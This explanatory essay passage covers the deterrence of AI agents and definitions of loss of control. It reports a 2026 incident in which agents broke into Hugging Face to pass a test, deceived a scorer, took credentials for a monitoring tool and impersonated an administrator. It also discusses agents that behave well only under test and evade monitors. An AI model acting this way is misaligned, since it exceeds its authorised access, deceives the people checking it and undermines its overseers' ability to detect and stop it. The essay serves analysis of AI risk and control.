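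Barnett answered that people also want different things, yet mostly live together in peace. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not just because their aims differ. Byrnes replied that a bargain with an agent capable of enormous harm may amount to extortion. People might pay it not to do the harm, but it could then demand more.

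The two men also disagreed about why people behave well. Byrnes thought people rarely work hard at deceiving others because nearly all of them want very much to fit in. Theft never occurs to such a person as an option, so they don't weigh its risks. He estimated that about 1 per cent of people lack this motive, and that most police officers and judges have it. He saw no reason to expect that powerful AIs would have it too.

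Barnett thought people avoid cheating mainly because it seldom benefits them, since societies have developed ways of punishing it. When ChatGPT made it easy to cheat on schoolwork, many students did. He argued that respect for property and contracts comes from culture, not biology, so AIs that had to cooperate would probably develop similar habits. Byrnes agreed that culture determines many of the norms, but thought the desire to follow them is innate.

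Barnett's school example is good evidence that people cheat more when they are unlikely to get caught, but it doesn't show that fear of getting caught is their only reason for honesty. If fear were the only reason, every student with access to ChatGPT and a lenient teacher would cheat.

### The premise about power and detection

Even if Barnett is wrong about human nature, his proposal could work for agents with no wish to fit in, provided that others can detect their crimes and take enough away from them. Byrnes doubted that these conditions would hold.

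He imagined an AI with 100 units of wealth that could commit a terrible crime and would have a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. It would end up with 200 units if it got away with the crime and lose everything if it was caught.

Obey the law: 100

Commit the crime: (0.6 × 200) + (0.4 × 0) = 120

The AI has an incentive to commit the crime unless the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. If it has put 50 units where no court can reach them, the crime is worth 140, and the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds. An AI that is better at hiding its actions is less likely to be detected, and one with more power is harder to penalise.

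Barnett expected AIs with their own goals to appear before AI far surpassed human abilities, while people still had substantial control over the physical world. He accepted that people's power to retaliate would shrink later, but thought AIs would by then have less reason to harm people. Byrnes pointed out that if AIs with no wish to fit in also did the policing, they would need to be policed too.

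The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence for each side. The agents expected a scorer to catch them and responded by trying to fool it, as Byrnes would predict. But many of them had tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and Barnett expected agents to deceive people when they had no legitimate way to reach their goals. A more informative test would give agents a task they can complete honestly and vary only the chance of getting caught.

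In the flour case, a stake might work well. Suppose the agent has $3,000 in savings, values them, and earns $50 for finding the price. If a court could take all its savings, breaking in would lose the agent money on average whenever the chance of getting caught was above 1.7 per cent ($50 ÷ $3,000). The supplier would also recover part of its loss. But an agent that runs for only an hour has no later use for the money. Property can restrain only agents that last and plan ahead, and those agents also have the most reason to protect themselves from being switched off.

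The three approaches deal with different versions of the case:

| What happened | Liability for people | An agent trained to obey the law | An agent with savings to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke in, and the supplier traced it | May compensate the supplier, if a court finds negligence | Would have refused | Would probably have been deterred |
| It broke in, and nobody could trace it | No help | Would have refused | Not deterred, if it expected this |
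| It crashed the site by accident, through lawful requests | Helps only if someone was careless | Little help | No deterrence, but some money for the supplier |

Training is the only one of the three that could protect the supplier from an agent that expects to go unpunished. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a legal requirement for agents to follow the law would need a way to determine whether an agent is law-following enough. Developers would presumably use tests, but an agent that can recognise a test may obey the law only during tests.

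## Do the warnings and incidents show that people could lose control of AI?

Fines, legal training and savings can restrain an agent only while somebody can still stop it or take something from it. People who warn about loss of control doubt that this will always be possible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stopped within days, but some experts think OpenAI had already lost control of them. Others think no loss of control has occurred. They disagree partly because they define "loss of control" differently.

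### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts that Bengio co-chairs, sets a much lower threshold. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the panel's first thematic brief in September 2026, people have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

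Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) described a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted results. They wrote their report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank.

| Definition | Must the loss be permanent? | Must it be large? | Must the AI intend it? |
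|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nearly. Regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. | It sets no size, but nobody at all can be in control. | No, though the report concentrates on systems that actively undermine control. |
| UN panel | No | No | No |
| IST | Not for ever, but the operator must be unable to reverse the results. | No. One operator is enough. | No. It is enough that people did not intend the results. |

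Under the UN panel's definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents for at least part of July, because it could not reliably constrain them. However, the panel's web page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, only calls the breach a warning of one possible route to loss of control. OpenAI did not lose control under the Safety Report's definition. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days, although it had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* in The New Indian Express.

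IST's definition is harder to apply because it leaves unclear whether an operator who is unaware of a problem is "able" to prevent it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but did not know that it needed to.

Other definitions are even looser. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise, defines loss of control to include cases where an AI system deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that definition covers the gym agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That could include Wiener's checkers program, whose programmer could not predict its play. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the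 term "poorly defined to date".

Which definition to use depends partly on the purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording because that wording separates potential catastrophes, which need their own emergency plans, from lesser failures. The UN panel's wording is better for catching problems early. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes another option, rating each case by severity and duration, which avoids having to decide whether it counts as loss of control.

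IST's warning levels are a scale of this kind, from 0 to 5. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in live use, three or more warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The July breach had most of these features, including deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, although it began in a test. At level 5, safeguards are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work. The breach did not reach level 5 because corrective measures worked.

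### The argument in four premises

The modern argument for why things could get that far has four premises:

1. Agents pursue goals past the limits that people set for them.
2. Agents become able to defeat the safeguards that enforce those limits.
3. People's ability to detect and correct such behaviour falls behind.
4. A failure eventually becomes too large or too lasting to reverse.

The first three premises are enough for loss of control as the UN panel defines it. The Safety Report's definition also requires the fourth.

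| Premise | In the early warnings | What later writers and events added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents go past their limits | Wiener's machine with the wrong purpose | Agents may recognise a limit and cross it anyway | Many incidents and tests |
| Agents defeat safeguards | Largely missing until Omohundro's chess robot | Large groups of agents can share what they find | A few real breaches, simulated attacks and trends in ability |
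| Detection and correction fall behind | Wiener's argument about speed | Agents may hide what they do or recognise a test | The dates in incident records, and tests of monitoring |
| The failure becomes irreversible | Turing and Good predicted such an outcome but barely explained it | Bengio and colleagues described how copies of a system might spread | Theory, and laboratory tests of some of the necessary abilities |

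Evidence about safeguards has changed quickly. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for as long as loss of control would require. When models undermined oversight in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Five months later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating for days. According to The New Indian Express, they also obtained the credentials for a security tool that was meant to monitor them.

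The Safety Report's judgement about self-copying has proved more accurate. It found that models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to run copies of themselves elsewhere, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The July agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but there is no sign that they set up a copy of their own model there. OpenAI could therefore end the attack by shutting down its own systems. An agent with working copies in several countries would be much harder to stop.

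*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, describes the evidence as about component capabilities. That evidence does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Direct evidence that a failure is irreversible may never come in time to be useful, because people would get it only by trying and failing to reverse one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described a general version of this "evidence dilemma" in its preliminary report in July. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, they may no longer be able to do much.

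A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the premise with the least evidence. Suppose someone is certain that agents exceed their limits. She gives a 50 per cent chance that they will become able to defeat safeguards, a 50 per cent chance that detection will then fall behind, and a 20 per cent chance that the failure will then be irreversible.

1.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

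Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. If she had been only 80 per cent sure of the first premise before the incidents, her total would have been 4 per cent, and becoming certain of that premise would have raised it by only one percentage point, to 5 per cent. Doubling her estimate for irreversibility would raise the total to 10 per cent. The incidents are also evidence about safeguards and detection, so they should change her total by more than one point, but they provide little evidence about irreversibility.

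All four premises concern AI systems that get past people's controls. People could also hand over control without any agent defeating a safeguard, as Chan and colleagues feared. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this losing control "to" AI and compare it to what happened in the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to a system that came to exist mainly to preserve itself. The break-ins of 2026 are poor evidence about this danger. It would be better evidence if a company wanted to stop using its agents and found it could not manage without them.

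### Those who see early instances

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, argued at a Hindustan Times summit in November 2026 that loss of control has already begun, citing "significant loss of control events". He said OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, and he is right by the UN panel's definition. He also warned that similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

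Russell also asked how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. Keeping it forever would be hard even if safeguards rarely failed. If they had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The condition about safeguards makes this statement compatible with the view that better security would have prevented the breach.

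The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says that the institute rehearsed such an emergency in April and June 2025. It ran exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The exercises identified this weakness a year before the breach, but they could not show that an emergency was likely, because the organisers wrote it into the scenario.

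80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, goes further in *'Warning shots' for AI*. It thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It has considered this the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so it was inclined to read the incidents as confirmation. But it made its prediction well before there was much evidence to fit it to.

Some of the starkest warnings come from people who work for AI developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the risks to cybersecurity and biology (Amodei). By September he was forecasting a far more capable swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. That month Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on the dangers with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Evan Hubinger, a safety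 researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Current trends make part of Amodei's forecast plausible. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

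| If task length doubles every | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

If the trend continues, a swarm in 2027 would therefore probably be more capable than the one in July 2026. But the trend only covers success at software tasks, not how well agents hide from monitors or whether they try to.

Critics suspect a commercial motive, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also implying that it is powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this "doom trolling". A commercial motive may explain why executives repeat such warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. It is also a less convincing explanation for some speakers, such as Hubinger, whose admission that his employer has no plan does little to promote the company.

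### Rogue, negligent or feral?

Much of the resistance to these warnings begins with an objection to the word "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides important issues. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, by a scholar of technology law, says the word suggests that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little about it. The scholar argues that software with no specified limits will predictably try every available way to reach its goal, so whoever left the limits out is responsible.

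The point about responsibility is a good one, but missing limits do not fully explain the July breach, because the agents knew they were breaking the test's rules. Avoiding the word "rogue" also doesn't change what they did. Moody himself describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's. He found this impersonation worrying, and he reports researchers' calls for a slowdown without dismissing them.

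The policy writer Samuel Hammond reserves the word "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. By his standard, the July agents merely misbehaved. They broke into other computers to do well on a test, and most did little to keep themselves running.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in The Economist that fears of an AI-induced "cyber-Armageddon" are overdone. Damage from the known incidents has indeed been limited, and nobody is known to have been hurt. But someone can agree with Martin about near-term cyberattacks and still worry about people losing control of much more capable systems.

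His Oxford colleagues Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, suggest the word "feral" instead. A feral thing was once tame, then slipped out of control and became worse than wild, like imported goats that destroy an island's vegetation. Their technological example is printing. Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books, but within decades cheap pamphlets were helping to spread religious revolt, which neither he nor other early printers could have predicted or contained. Rulers later regained some control over printing, for instance by commissioning the King James Bible.

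"Feral" has some advantages over "rogue". It doesn't suggest that an agent is wicked, and it implies that somebody used to be in charge of it. Ravetz and colleagues also use the term to argue that a hurried attempt to regain control can make matters worse. A quick patch might only move bad behaviour to a place where fewer people are looking. They recommend small, reversible measures, and want critics to help judge the results.

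The metaphor is less helpful for explaining what happened in July. People, not printing presses, looked for ways around the censors. Goats are a closer match because they act for themselves, but they became a lasting problem by breeding without their owners, which AI agents have not yet done. Ravetz and colleagues reject both panic and complacency, so their argument counts against the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but not against the claim that people could lose control.

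### Would ordinary security have been enough?

A more serious objection is that people contained and repaired these failures, as they do with most computer break-ins. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Security engineers have dealt with all four for decades. The panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident. One expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

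Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's incidents. It argues that the environments meant to contain both companies' models proved unreliable, and that neither company's models suddenly became uncontrollable. The remedy would be familiar measures such as least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. On this view, the incidents are evidence that developers were careless in 2026, but no more evidence of a coming loss of control than the Morris worm was in 1988.

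The best reply is that containment worked partly because the agents were not more capable. The July agents hid little and barely resisted when Hugging Face locked them out, but more capable agents might conceal their plans and prepare another way in.

The UN brief gives a reason to expect this kind of problem to get worse as AI improves. Greater competence usually helps when a system gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request. But if a system is competently pursuing a goal that its users do not want, better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour. Ordinary security flaws are also dangerous, but a system pursuing such a goal can search for more flaws to exploit.

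The number of agents matters as well as their ability. The Safety Report recommends several independent layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose there are four layers and each stops nine attempts in ten. A single attempt gets through all four only once in 10,000 times. But if 20,000 agents make one attempt each, at least one will probably succeed:

Four layers: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86, or 86 per cent

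Five layers: 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.18, or 18 per cent

If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's success may be enough for all of them. The second line supports those who trust security, because one more layer of the same quality cuts the risk by more than three-quarters. But the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and an agent that understands the layers could look for a weakness that several share.

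If supporters of this reply take every contained incident to show only that the agents were not yet capable enough, no contained incident could count against it. They could make it testable by predicting, for example, that more capable models will take longer to catch when safeguards stay the same. Some results already point that way, such as GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of simulated attacks and GPT-6.2 Astra's greater success at evading monitors. However, ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software greatly reduced attacks in some of OpenAI's own tests.

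The newsletter AI as Normal Technology is sceptical of predictions of sudden upheaval. Its essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. The essay expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace if developers invest in research, turn known methods into usable tools and change how they run their organisations. It also favours making companies liable for what their agents do.

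The UN panel found that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The newsletter's optimism is compatible with this finding because it concerns what could happen with enough investment, not what is happening now. Both positions undermine the claim that July's repairs settle the matter. The repairs show only that people could control those agents, with the abilities they had then, once they knew what was going on.

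### Containing agents and controlling them

After the summer's incidents, developers moved quickly to restrict what their agents could reach. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that this is not enough, because people cannot contain or control what they cannot detect, and their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

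To control an agent, people need to limit what it can reach (containment), know what it is doing, and be able to redirect or stop it. A developer who relies on containment alone may not find out when containment fails. OpenAI had several warnings, but it needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to get a full picture of what its agents had done, according to The New Indian Express.

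Containment is also less practical outside the laboratory. The Safety Report lists three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the connected systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. Restricting these makes an agent safer but often less useful. For example, an agent that cannot open websites cannot search for cheaper flour for the baker. Customers pay for agents that can read their email and spend their money, so in ordinary use people will have to rely more on detecting and correcting mistakes.

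Banks are working on both kinds of protection. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop agents that exceed their authority. In June, India's central bank proposed that financial firms should be able to override, suspend or deactivate their AI models, including through a kill switch.

A kill switch reduces the time needed to stop an agent, but not the time needed to notice that it is doing harm. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions an hour, and staff need 24 hours to notice and one more to shut it down, for a total of 2,500 harmful actions. An instant kill switch would prevent only 100 of them, whereas noticing within an hour would prevent 2,300. If a later agent worked ten times as fast, staff would have to notice and stop it within two and a half hours to keep the total at 2,500.
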